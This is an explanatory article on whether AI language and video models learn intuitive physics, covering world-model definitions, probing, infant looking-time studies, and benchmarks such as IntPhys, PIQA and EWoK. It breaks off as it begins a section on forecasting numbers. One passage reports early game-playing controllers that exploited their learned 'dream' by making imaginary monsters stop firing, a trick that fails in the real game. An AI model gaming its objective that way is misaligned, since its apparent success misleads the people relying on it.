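# Do AI systems model the physical world? What intuitive physics tests show about language and video models

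## What does it mean for an AI system to model the physical world?

When a ball rolls across a table and behind a screen, a person watching expects the same ball, with the same size and colour, to come out the other side at roughly the right moment. They expect it to still exist while hidden (psychologists call this object permanence) and to travel along an unbroken path rather than jump from one edge of the screen to the other (continuity). If a brick stands in its way behind the screen, they expect the ball to stop, because it can't pass through (solidity). Together with expectations about falling, support and collisions, these make up intuitive physics, which is what people expect of everyday objects without equations or schooling.

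Researchers want to know whether AI systems that learn from text or video pick up the same expectations. People often phrase this as whether such systems have a "world model", and much of the disagreement comes from using that term in different ways.

### Intuitive physics and school physics

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes intuitive physics as what lets us deal with the physical world in practice. We use it to find a safe spot for a coffee cup on a cluttered table or to stack books. Solving physics problems is a different skill. Suppose a ball rolls at half a metre per second behind a screen one metre wide. A student can divide to work out that it will reappear after two seconds. Someone who can't divide still looks towards the far edge at about the right time, whereas a pocket calculator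 gets the exact answer without having any expectations about how balls move.

So a high mark in a physics exam is weak evidence that an AI system models how a ball behaves. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) connect this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks trivial for living things can be very hard for machines, and vice versa.

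Researchers disagree about where people get these expectations. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes one long-standing theory, that people learn rules from experience and extend them to similar cases. If a half-supported cup fell off the kitchen table, for example, a half-supported plate probably will too. The rival "core knowledge" hypothesis is that humans have systems for representing objects from birth or from very early on. For AI, the dispute becomes a practical question of how much about objects builders must put in by hand and how much a network can learn for itself.

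### Where the term "world model" comes from

The idea goes back to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking works by running a "small-scale model" of outside events. An engineer designing a bridge translates girders and loads into numbers, reasons with the numbers, and translates the result into a prediction about whether the bridge will bear a train. Craik suspected that the nervous system does something similar.

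On this account, a model has to share the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates but doesn't have to resemble it visually. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies so that the result rose and fell as the tide does. Craik also warned that any such model must break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from what it imitates.

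Neural-network researchers took up the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s. One of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber, returned to it with David Ha in *World Models* (2018), which popularized the term "world model" in modern AI. Their system learned to play two simple video games and had three parts. A vision part compressed each frame into a short code, 32 numbers long in the car-racing game. A memory part predicted the next code by learning the probability P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t), where z is the code, a is the action just taken and h is a running memory of what came before. A very small controller then chose the actions.

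In the second game, the player dodges fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller for this game entirely inside the memory part's own predictions, which they called a dream. They then moved it to the real game, where it survived well. But the dream also had the sort of breakdown Craik had in mind. Some early controllers found ways of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from ever firing, a trick that does nothing in the real game.

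Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of a company that builds such systems, puts action at the centre of the definition. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that takes the state of the world at one moment, plus an action one imagines taking, and predicts the state at the next moment. There is also a shorter version, which Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press quotes in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026): a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". For the ball, this means more than expecting it at the far edge. It means predicting that a hand at the far edge will stop it, and that lifting the screen early will reveal it partway along. (A system with such a model can plan, by trying out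 actions internally before taking one.)

The model can leave out a lot, such as the pattern on the tablecloth. According to a recent survey, also titled *World Models* (2026), it needs only the aspects of experience that suffice for useful prediction and control.

Current usage is looser than any of this. Makers of video generators, robots and game engines have all written "world model" into their technical plans, as Cao Xiuying reports in *Science and Technology Daily*'s *世界模型* (2026), an article in Chinese. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs tried to sort out the confusion in June 2026 with *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The essay starts from a loop familiar from robotics. An agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, the agent receives an observation that shows only part of that state, and the agent acts again. World Labs then classifies systems by the piece of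 the loop that they output:

- A renderer outputs observations, meaning pixels for people to look at. Given the ball, it draws a screen with nothing visible behind it, and later a ball coming out.
- A simulator outputs state. It gives the ball's position and speed throughout, including while the screen hides it.
- A planner outputs actions, such as where to move a hand to catch the ball.

World Labs considers the simulator the most consequential of these, but it sells roughly that kind of product, so its ranking deserves some caution. Sorting systems by their outputs is still useful, but it doesn't show what happens inside them. World Labs also claims that a renderer has no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure, which needs separate evidence about the renderer's internal workings. A network that outputs only pixels might still keep track of the hidden ball, because doing so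 would help it draw the right pixels later.

A world model, in the sense that matters for the ball, is an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. This definition is close to Craik's. A product's label doesn't show whether it contains such a representation, so a chatbot might contain one even if nobody markets it as a world model.

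### Three standards of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect that an AI system models the physical world is that it behaves as if it does. For example, when shown a ball going behind a screen, it predicts that the ball will reappear at the far edge. Behaviour is usually the only evidence available for commercial systems whose internals are closed to outsiders.

But a system can give right answers without modeling the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a tic-tac-toe program that consists of a table listing sequences of moves and the boards they lead to. Its predictions are perfect, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Similarly, a program could store ten thousand clips of balls and screens, match each new clip to the nearest stored one, and replay the ending. It would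 show the ball coming out at the right time without having tracked where the ball was behind the screen.

A second, more demanding standard is that researchers can read the relevant information from the system's internal activity. They record a network's activity while the ball is out of sight and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the ball's position from the recording. If the probe succeeds on clips it wasn't trained on, the network's activity contains information about the ball's position.

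Li and colleagues state the condition precisely. Let w be the real scene, α the camera that turns the scene into video, f₁ the part of the network that turns video into internal activity, and g the probe. Let φ(w) be the ball's true position on the table. The network contains a model of the ball's position if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least approximately and across the whole range of scenes. In words, probing the network gives the same answer as measuring the table. Both g and φ have to be simple functions. A complicated enough probe could work out the position by itself, and then the credit would belong to the probe.

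Li and colleagues also require that an equally simple probe fail on the raw input before they count a world model as "learned". Suppose a white ball of fixed size moves at a steady speed against a black background towards a black screen. In any frame where the ball is visible, its position is a weighted sum of the pixel brightnesses. If the ball was at p₁ in one frame and p₂ in the next, it will be at 2p₂ − p₁ in the frame after that, hidden or not, and this is a weighted sum of the brightnesses in those first two frames. A linear probe could therefore read the hidden ball's position directly from the earlier pixels, so finding the same position inside a network would prove little about what the network had learned.

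Even if the network worked out the ball's position itself, it may not use that position to make predictions. Li and colleagues imagine internal activity that splits into two portions, with the world model in one and the rest of the network using only the other. A probe could then find the ball's position even though it has no effect on the network's prediction. The prediction might instead come from a learned pattern that things that vanish at the left edge of the screen reappear at the right edge a second later. That pattern would give wrong predictions if the screen were twice as wide or had a brick behind it.

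Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same distinction in neuroscience and philosophy. They separate whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is relevant to a goal, whether it is in a format that later stages could easily process, and whether those stages use it. For instance, the signal leaving the retina already contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing. A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a convenient format, but it can't show that the system uses it.

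The third standard is therefore that the system uses the information to predict or act, and does so in new situations. Researchers test for use by altering the network's internal activity so that the probe places the ball further back behind the screen, then checking whether the network predicts a later exit. Li and colleagues cite an early example of this method from outside physics. Alec Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a network trained on Amazon reviews whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Setting that unit to different fixed values made the network write positive or negative text.

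The definition requires new situations because a network may use the ball's position only in clips much like those it trained on. Li and colleagues suspect that such "local" world models are the most we can expect to find in general-purpose systems. Philosophers disagree about whether the definition should include use. Harding proposed in 2023 that a network represents something only if it uses the information for a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that tying representation to single tasks makes the notion less general, so it explains less. Use is still hard to do without as a standard of evidence, because information about the ball that the system doesn't use can't explain its predictions.

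Negative results are also hard to interpret. When a probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be encoded in a format that kind of probe can't detect. A system that gives the wrong answer about the ball might still represent the ball's position internally but not use it to answer.

### Five kinds of system

The systems that researchers test differ in what their training makes them predict, and also in what they output.

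| Kind of system | What it learns to predict | What it outputs | For the ball and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The next word of a text | Text | The next sentence of a written description |
| Vision-language model | The next word, given text and images or video | Text | An answer to a question about a clip |
| Pixel predictor | The missing parts of a video, as a picture | Pixels | The missing frames themselves |
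| Latent predictor | A learned summary of the missing parts | Numbers | A summary of the frames to come |
| Video generator | In many cases, a less noisy version of a noisy video | New video | A fresh clip of what happens next |

A language model trained only on text never sees a ball, so anything it learns about balls comes from what people have written. Predicting the next word is manageable because the vocabulary is finite, so the network can assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Vision-language models also take images or video as input, but they still answer in text. The ones that Garrido and colleagues examined were not trained to predict what a video would show next.

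Pixel predictors such as VideoMAEv2 are trained to reconstruct hidden parts of video clips. LeCun objects that most of the detail in a video can't be predicted from what came before, and that nobody knows how to write down a probability distribution over all possible frames. A network that has to reproduce every flicker of light on a table is being trained on details that no model of the world could predict.

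LeCun's alternative is latent prediction, which Meta's V-JEPA uses. An encoder network turns video into a numerical summary, and a predictor network uses the summary of the visible part to predict the summary of the hidden part. Because the two networks train together, the encoder can drop unpredictable details and may keep useful ones, such as the position of a ball. The known danger is "collapse", in which the encoder produces the same summary for every video, making prediction trivial and the summary useless. Because V-JEPA doesn't output images or text, researchers measure its "surprise", the gap between the summary it predicted and the summary of what the video then showed.

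Many video generators are diffusion models. Developers add noise to real videos and train a network to take each noisy version a small step back towards the original. To make a new video, the network starts from noise and repeats the step many times, guided by a text prompt, an image or an opening clip. The kinds of model overlap. World Labs describes its *Atlas* (2026) as a diffusion model that also generates "what comes next" from everything in its input, and it outputs three-dimensional scenes as well as video. Anyone can watch a generated clip and see whether the ball comes out from behind the screen, but you can't tell from the clip alone whether anything in the network kept track of the ball while it was hidden.

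## How can you test what an infant or a machine expects of objects?

A five-month-old can't say where a hidden ball has gone, and the video model V-JEPA outputs only numbers, but researchers can run a violation-of-expectation test on both. They show two events that are as alike as possible, except that one is physically impossible, and compare how much surprise each event produces. For infants, the usual measure of surprise is how long they look. For video models, it is how far the model's prediction was from what the video then showed.

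### The screen and the hidden box

The test grew out of a disagreement with Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose theory dominated research on infant thinking for much of the 20th century. Piaget noticed that if you cover a toy with a cloth, infants under about nine months don't lift the cloth to get it, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that young infants don't know that a hidden object still exists. But perhaps they knew where the toy was and couldn't combine the two actions. To find out, researchers needed a test that didn't involve reaching.

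Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage. It swung like a drawbridge through 180 degrees, from lying flat towards the infant to lying flat on the far side. Twenty-one infants, with an average age of five months and 12 days, sat on a parent's lap and watched the screen swing back and forth with nothing behind it until they lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. An infant counted as habituated when its looking time over three trials in a row fell to half or less of what it had been on the first three. This took about seven trials on average.

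The experimenters then stood a bright yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it touched the box at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees as though the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box where it had been. The experimenters did this with a one-way mirror, changing the lighting halfway through to switch the infant's view to an identical stage with no box. Each infant saw the two events in alternation, usually three times each. Observers who couldn't see the stage watched the infant through peepholes and timed how long the infant looked.

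The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, even though it showed the full swing they had already grown tired of. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0004). An infant who had forgotten about the box should have looked longer at the possible event, because the short swing was more novel.

To check whether infants simply find a full swing more interesting to watch, Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 more infants with the box standing to one side, out of the screen's path, so that neither swing was impossible. These infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds expect the hidden box to go on existing in a particular place and expect the screen not to pass through it. The full swing is surprising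 only to an infant who has both expectations, which are called object permanence and solidity.

### Which expectations appear first

In *Origins of knowledge*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) extended the method to other kinds of motion. In one experiment, four-month-olds first watched an object fall to the floor of a stage. The experimenters then added a solid shelf above the floor, partly hid the stage with a screen and dropped the object behind it. When they removed the screen, the object was either on the shelf or on the floor underneath, which it could only have reached by passing through the shelf. Infants looked longer when it was on the floor. Spelke and colleagues concluded from such experiments that infants' early reasoning about objects is consistent with continuity and solidity, but not yet with gravity or inertia (the principle that objects don't change their motion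 spontaneously).

Later studies established roughly when infants develop different expectations about objects. The examples below come from *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, a review of the method by Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024).

| Age of infants | Event that they looked at longer |
|---|---|
| 2.5 months | An object rolls through an obstacle behind a screen |
| 3.5 months | The screen swings through the hidden box (only infants who habituated quickly) |
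| 4.5 months | A box stays in midair after a hand lets go of it |
| 5.5 months | A tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen without showing in its high window |
| 7.5 months | A dotted ball goes behind a narrow screen and a striped one comes out |
| 11.5 months | A green ball goes behind a narrow screen and a red one comes out |

These ages depend a lot on the set-up. In one experiment, 4.5-month-old girls looked longer when an object appeared to roll through an obstacle, but boys of that age didn't, perhaps because depth perception matures later in boys. With a different layout, both sexes passed at 2.5 months. Different expectations about gravity also develop at different ages. Infants of 4.5 months seem to expect a released box to fall, though Spelke and colleagues found no general grasp of gravity at about that age.

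Infants' early expectations of continuity and solidity are a large part of the case for the core knowledge hypothesis. *Core Knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) proposes that people are born with a small number of separate systems, rather than one general-purpose learning system or a huge collection of specialized ones. Each system represents one kind of thing: objects and how they push each other, agents and their goals, numbers of things, or the geometry of places. In this view, later skills and beliefs build on these systems.

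Looking times alone can't show that any of this is inborn. An infant of 2.5 months has already spent about ten weeks among objects, and Margoni and colleagues accept that the method typically reveals little about how infants acquired an expectation. The debate continues. When Spelke restated the hypothesis in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), the journal printed more than fifty pages of commentaries alongside it.

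### Does longer looking show understanding?

Some psychologists think the infants in the screen experiment weren't surprised. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, proposed that the infants preferred the movement they already knew. Infants often prefer a familiar sight until they have taken it in, and then switch to preferring a new one.

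Bogartz and colleagues put the two explanations into one equation. Let L be an infant's general level of looking, CS the effect of a change in the screen's movement, CB the effect of a change in whether a box is present, and P the effect of seeing something impossible. Each effect counts as a plus when it applies and a minus when it doesn't. For an infant habituated to the full swing with no box, the predicted looking times are:

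- Impossible event (full swing, box): L − CS + CB + P
- Possible event (short swing, box): L + CS + CB − P

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2P − 2CS. This is positive if P is positive, which is how Baillargeon and colleagues interpreted their result. But it is also positive if P is zero and CS is negative, meaning infants know nothing about impossibility and prefer the familiar swing. The main 1985 experiment couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

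So Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to different events, including the impossible one, and tested all of them on the full set. In a second experiment, 52 infants saw only three or seven familiarization trials, and those who saw three were more likely to prefer the familiar swing. The researchers concluded that familiarity and novelty determined looking times and that impossibility had no effect.

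Margoni and colleagues, who include Baillargeon, disagree, so this is partly a defence of her own work. They point out that a preference for the full swing should also have appeared when the box stood to one side, and overall it didn't. Further evidence comes from Baillargeon's *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (1987), which repeated the test with younger infants. The 3.5-month-olds who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who failed to habituate looked equally at both events. If infants look longer because they are still taking in the full swing, those who failed to habituate should have been the ones who looked longer at the impossible event. The experiment with the box in midair is even harder to explain by familiarity, because it had no habituation trials.

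*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) tested the novelty explanation on a larger scale. It pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants and measured responses to new and unexpected events in the same experiments. Infants looked about 1.7 seconds longer at something new but expected than at the last habituation trial, and about 2.1 seconds longer at something unexpected than at something new but expected. If novelty alone explained the second increase, the two should rise and fall together, but infants who habituated faster showed a bigger response to new sights and no bigger response to unexpected ones.

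This is good evidence that novelty doesn't explain everything, though it could still explain any single experiment. The 1985 study isn't among the 76, many of which concern agents and their goals. Kunin and colleagues also found mixed evidence that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. One correction for this cut the effect of unexpected events from 0.29 to 0.17 standard deviations, which is small but still above zero. Other measures don't always agree with looking time. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) measured the pupils of infants aged nine to ten months and found no clear sign of the response.

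Tests that measure where children look can conflict with tests that require them to act. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood turned the shelf experiment into a game in which children had to find the object themselves, and two-year-olds failed. When young infants fail to retrieve a hidden object, the usual explanation is that they can't keep it in mind and plan how to reach it at the same time. That seems less convincing for two-year-olds, who have been pulling covers off toys for more than a year.

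Even a clean result shows only whether an event was surprising, not how surprising it was. Margoni and colleagues warn that if infants look four seconds longer in one experiment and two seconds longer in another, the first event wasn't necessarily twice as surprising.

### From looking time to prediction error

A video model doesn't get bored, and researchers can read its prediction errors directly instead of inferring surprise from behaviour. Garrido and colleagues define surprise at time t as

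S_t = ‖ p(f(V_{t:t+C})) − g(V_{t:t+C+M}) ‖₁

Here V is the video, C is the number of past frames the model gets as context, and M is the number of future frames it must predict. The encoder f summarizes the context, and the predictor p uses that summary to predict a summary of the future frames. The second encoder, g, processes the whole stretch of video, and researchers keep only the part of its output that describes the future frames. For a pixel predictor, the target is the future picture itself, with rescaled brightness values.

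The bars with the small 1 mean that you subtract one list of numbers from the other and add up the differences, ignoring any minus signs. If the model predicted (0.2, 0.7) and the video gave (0.5, 0.1), the surprise would be 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, though real summaries are much longer lists.

Repeating this calculation along the length of a video produces a curve. The table below shows three such curves, with numbers invented for illustration. In the plain scene, a ball rolls behind a screen, which then lifts to reveal either the ball or nothing. The busy scene repeats the possible version, where the ball is still there, in front of a tree with moving leaves.

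| Moment | Plain scene, ball still there (possible) | Plain scene, ball gone (impossible) | Busy scene, ball still there (possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen on an empty stage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2. Ball rolls in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3. Ball goes behind the screen | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4. Nothing moves on the stage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5. Screen lifts | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 6. Stage in full view | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
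| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.45** | **0.50** |
| **Maximum** | **0.50** | **0.70** | **0.55** |

In pairwise scoring, researchers check which of the two plain clips has the higher surprise. The impossible clip has the higher average, 0.45 to 0.35, so the model gets the pair right. The average works well here because the clips are identical until the screen lifts, so the surprise before that point cancels out. The maximum can fail on pairs. If the ball's arrival at moment 2 had produced a surprise of 0.80 in both clips, their maxima would tie, but their averages would still differ by 0.10.

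In single-video scoring, the model must classify each clip without comparing it to its partner, so one cut-off has to work for every clip. With averages, no cut-off works in this example, because the possible clip with the leaves (0.50) scores higher than the impossible clip (0.45). With maxima, any cut-off between 0.55 and 0.70 classifies all three clips correctly. Garrido and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested V-JEPA on IntPhys, a set of videos modelled on the infant experiments, where averages worked better for pairs and maxima worked better for single videos.

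Pairwise scoring is lenient because it counts any difference in the right direction as a full success. For V-JEPA's object permanence pairs, typical surprise was about 0.56 and the average gap was about 0.008, or just over 1%. Garrido and colleagues also used the context length C that gave the best score for each physical principle, an advantage infants don't get. They found that using a fixed length lowered V-JEPA's results only a little.

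A model can make a large prediction error even when nothing impossible happens. Suppose a ball rolls into a forked tunnel and could come out on either side. A model that makes one definite guess will be badly wrong about half the time, although both outcomes are ordinary. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, raises the general problem in Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025), saying that V-JEPA lacks a proper way to encode uncertainty. Closely matched pairs of clips reduce the problem because both clips are usually about equally hard to predict up to the critical moment.

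### Asking models that only output text

This formula doesn't apply to vision-language models, so researchers questioned them in words. Garrido and colleagues showed each model two videos, told it that both came from a simulator and exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which one. They shuffled the order in case a model favoured the first or second video. They counted an answer that both videos were plausible as wrong, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to choose about 10–15% of the time.

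When a model is openly available, researchers can examine the probabilities behind its answer. Asked which of two videos is impossible, Qwen2-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "1" and "2". Dividing P("1") by P("1") + P("2") gives a graded score rather than a single choice. This score was often close to 0.5, which means the model barely favored either video.

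*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to IntPhys. The researchers show these models one video at a time and ask whether its events are plausible. Because answers can change with the wording of the prompt, or even between identical runs, they try several prompts and report each model's best result. For the human volunteers they take a majority vote of three, so the comparison favours the models.

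Asking a model about an event is a different test from measuring its surprise, because the model must interpret the instructions, detect the relevant event and turn what it detected into an answer. A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps. Similarly, an infant who doesn't lift a cloth to reach a toy hidden under it may still know that the toy is there.

### Why IntPhys uses four videos per scene

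A model could also pass a simple test for the wrong reason. If the impossible clip always ended with an empty stage, a model that had a high prediction error for every empty stage would get full marks. IntPhys blocks this by building each scene as a set of four videos, two possible and two impossible, in which the same ending is possible after one beginning and impossible after the other. For object permanence, the set looks like this:

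| Before the screen hides the stage | Screen lifts: ball there | Screen lifts: stage empty |
|---|---|---|
| There is a ball | Possible | Impossible |
| There is no ball | Impossible | Possible |

The model with the high error for empty stages picks the empty ending as the impossible one in both rows. This is right in the top row but wrong in the bottom row, where there was never a ball, so the model scores 50%, the same as guessing. Single-video scoring gives the same result, since the model classifies two of the four clips correctly. To do better, a model has to combine what was on the stage before with what is there afterwards.

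The design works for other principles too. In an example from Bordes and colleagues, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. If the brick is there, the ball should hit it and change course, and if not, the ball should roll straight on, so each outcome is possible in one case and impossible in the other.

Four-video sets can't remove every unwanted clue, such as a slight difference in how a computer compressed two clips. Researchers can look for such clues by testing untrained networks, whose connections are still random. These networks have learned nothing about objects, so a score reliably above 50% points to a flaw in the videos. The test serves as a control, as putting the box to one side did with infants. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks scored about 51% on IntPhys but between 54% and 58% on several parts of GRASP, another widely used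 set of videos.

A third set, InfLevel, uses real footage. The versions that Garrido and colleagues used differ in several ways:

| | IntPhys (development set) | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | About 360, simulated | About 4,000, simulated | About 4,000, real |
| Variety of scenes | High | Low | Low |
| What it tests | Object permanence, continuity, shape constancy | Ten principles, including support, gravity, inertia and collision | Object permanence, gravity, solidity |
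| Main difficulty | Small, with only three principles | Designed for single videos, and contains clues unrelated to physics | Gravity and solidity need information from an earlier clip |

The earlier clip in InfLevel-lab shows the objects that the experimenter is about to use, and the gravity and solidity questions can't be answered without it. A model that can hold only a few seconds of video may therefore fail them because it has forgotten the clip, regardless of what it has learned about falling or solid objects. IntPhys 2 also demands more of a model's memory, because its 1,416 realistic simulated videos last about ten seconds each and some hide an object by turning the camera away and back.

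## What do models trained on text alone know about physical events?

A language model trained only on text has to learn about physical events from people's descriptions of them. Suppose someone knocks a glass off a kitchen counter, and it falls onto the tiles and breaks. You could argue that written English contains most of what a model needs to predict this, or that it leaves out the most basic parts.

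### What people write about a falling glass

Models could learn some physics from text because descriptions reflect how the things they describe behave. When a glass falls off a counter in a story or accident report, words like "shattered" and "swept up" tend to follow, while a plastic cup is more likely to bounce. A network that predicts the next word makes fewer errors if it learns this difference between glass and plastic. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which text-trained models learned a lot about things that people normally know through their senses.

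One reason to doubt that text alone teaches models about physical events is that people seldom write down what their readers already know. They rarely mention that a dropped glass went down rather than up, or that a glass stayed on the counter. Researchers call this reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of news reports, which mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. A model that predicted events based on how often text mentions them might predict that a glass on a counter usually ends up on the floor.

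Under-reporting should impair some judgments more than others. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), it makes likely and unlikely events hard to tell apart, because writers dwell on the unlikely ones. Impossible events hardly appear in text, so models correctly give them low probabilities. This suggests that a text-trained model should be better at rejecting a glass that sinks through a solid floor than at estimating how often a glass survives the fall. But hardly anyone writes that a glass didn't sink through the floor. To tell impossible events from those too obvious to mention, the model has to use indirect evidence, such as sentences in which someone finds the pieces on the floor.

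Researchers have studied reporting bias most closely with colour, where the right answers are easy to collect. Smaller models such as GPT-2 exaggerated the bias in their training text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger text-only models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that larger models can overcome some of this bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites a study that found similar gaps in blind people, who depend on text and speech for information about colour. Their beliefs about the colours of animals matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

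Another objection is that text provides no feedback. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports the view that people develop basic mental skills by pursuing goals in the physical and social world, whereas language models learn passively. For example, a child who pushes a cup off a table immediately sees what happens and can try it again.

### PIQA and household tricks

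The best-known text test of physical common sense is PIQA, short for Physical Interaction: Question Answering. In each question, the model gets a goal and must choose between two proposed ways of achieving it. In one example, the goal is to find something lost on a carpet, and the choices are to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a solid seal or with a hair net. The hair net is correct because air can pass through it.

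While writing the questions for *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) found that people asked to think of tasks and tools mostly named the obvious ones, such as forks and hammers. So they showed the question writers pages from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself projects, to remind them of odder uses for everyday things. Each writer supplied a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that doesn't. In about 60% of questions, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. The researchers then used an algorithm to remove questions with stylistic clues to the answer.

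On the PIQA test, RoBERTa scored 77%, GPT 69% and BERT 67%, where guessing would get 50%. All three are text-only models, and each was first trained on about 16,000 practice questions. People scored 95%, but that figure is for the majority vote of people who had passed a qualifying test. PIQA is still in use, and *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a family of small models, lists scores between about 76% and 82% for a range of small open models.

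A right answer on PIQA may not involve much physics. The hair net is a household tip of the kind people write down, so a model may have learned the tip itself. To see what such scores predict, Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 open models PIQA and three other common-sense benchmarks, then tested the models on eight further tasks. After they allowed for model size and general ability, the benchmarks were most informative about two tasks, one that requires tracking physical states through a short story and one about people's false beliefs. They found little evidence that the physical benchmarks measure a distinct physical ability.

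A model's skill in the language of the test also affects its score. *Global PIQA* (2025) includes 103 everyday questions, many of them physical, translated into 131 language varieties with four possible answers each. Some closed commercial systems average over 90%. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B averages 88% in European languages but 61% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. Because the questions are the same in every language, this gap probably has more to do with how well the model handles each language than with what it has learned about objects.

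### EWoK and minimal pairs

EWoK is better at separating physical knowledge from familiarity with particular sentences. Its items are minimal pairs, meaning that they are alike except for the one feature that changes the right answer. One of its templates, filled in with a glass, gives four combinations:

| | The glass is moving toward the ground | The glass is moving away from the ground |
|---|---|---|
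| Ali dropped the glass | Plausible | Implausible |
| Ali lifted the glass | Implausible | Plausible |

Call the first sentences C₁ (dropped) and C₂ (lifted), and the second sentences T₁ (toward) and T₂ (away). A model gets half a point for each of these comparisons:

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂)

P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

A model should assign "moving toward the ground" a higher probability after "dropped" than after "lifted", and "moving away" a higher probability after "lifted" than after "dropped". Each comparison uses the same second sentence on both sides, so how common that sentence is doesn't affect the result. As with the four-video sets in IntPhys, the model has to combine what came before with what came after.

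Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 models, all trained on text alone, and 1,262 people. The best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80% overall, and people scored 95%. These are some of the results by subject:

| Subject | Example of what the model must connect | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being rude and insulting someone | 85.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
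| Material dynamics | Liquid and pouring | 81.6% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Physical dynamics | A rotating speck and a rolling object | 70.6% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Physical interactions | Dropping and moving toward the ground | 67.2% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| Physical relations | Taking up more space and being bigger | 62.7% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Spatial relations | Left of one thing and right of another | 61.5% | 74.9% | 95.8% |

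The gap between social and physical interactions is consistent with under-reporting, because people often write about insults but rarely about which way a dropped object moves. The pattern has exceptions, since models did well on materials and averaged only 68% on questions about people's preferences and other traits. Sentence length and word frequency also affected the scores, but the topic still had an effect after the researchers controlled for them.

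Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained largely on text generated by other language models, scored the 92% in physical dynamics. Perhaps such text spells out obvious facts that human writers skip. If so, under-reporting comes from what people choose to write, and more explicit text could fix it without pictures. But this result comes from one model on 75 items, and its predecessor, Phi-1, was among the worst models overall.

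Ivanova and colleagues also found that most models did worse when asked directly. MPT-7B scored 73% when the researchers compared its probabilities. When asked to rate each combination from 1 to 5, it usually gave every combination the same rating, and it rated the plausible one higher only 2% of the time.

The newest models in that study date from early 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about today's systems. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of everyday questions, suggests that progress has been uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 80%. The older GPT-4o got 87% on questions about growth and scale, which often resemble famous puzzles, but 0% on questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint. GPT-4o's training included images, so a shortage of images can't fully explain the 0% score.

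### Forecasting numbers

Some researchers give language models measurements instead of questions. If a glass falls from a counter 0.9 metres high, its height every tenth of a second is 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.46 and 0.12 metres. A language model can treat these numbers as text and predict what comes next.

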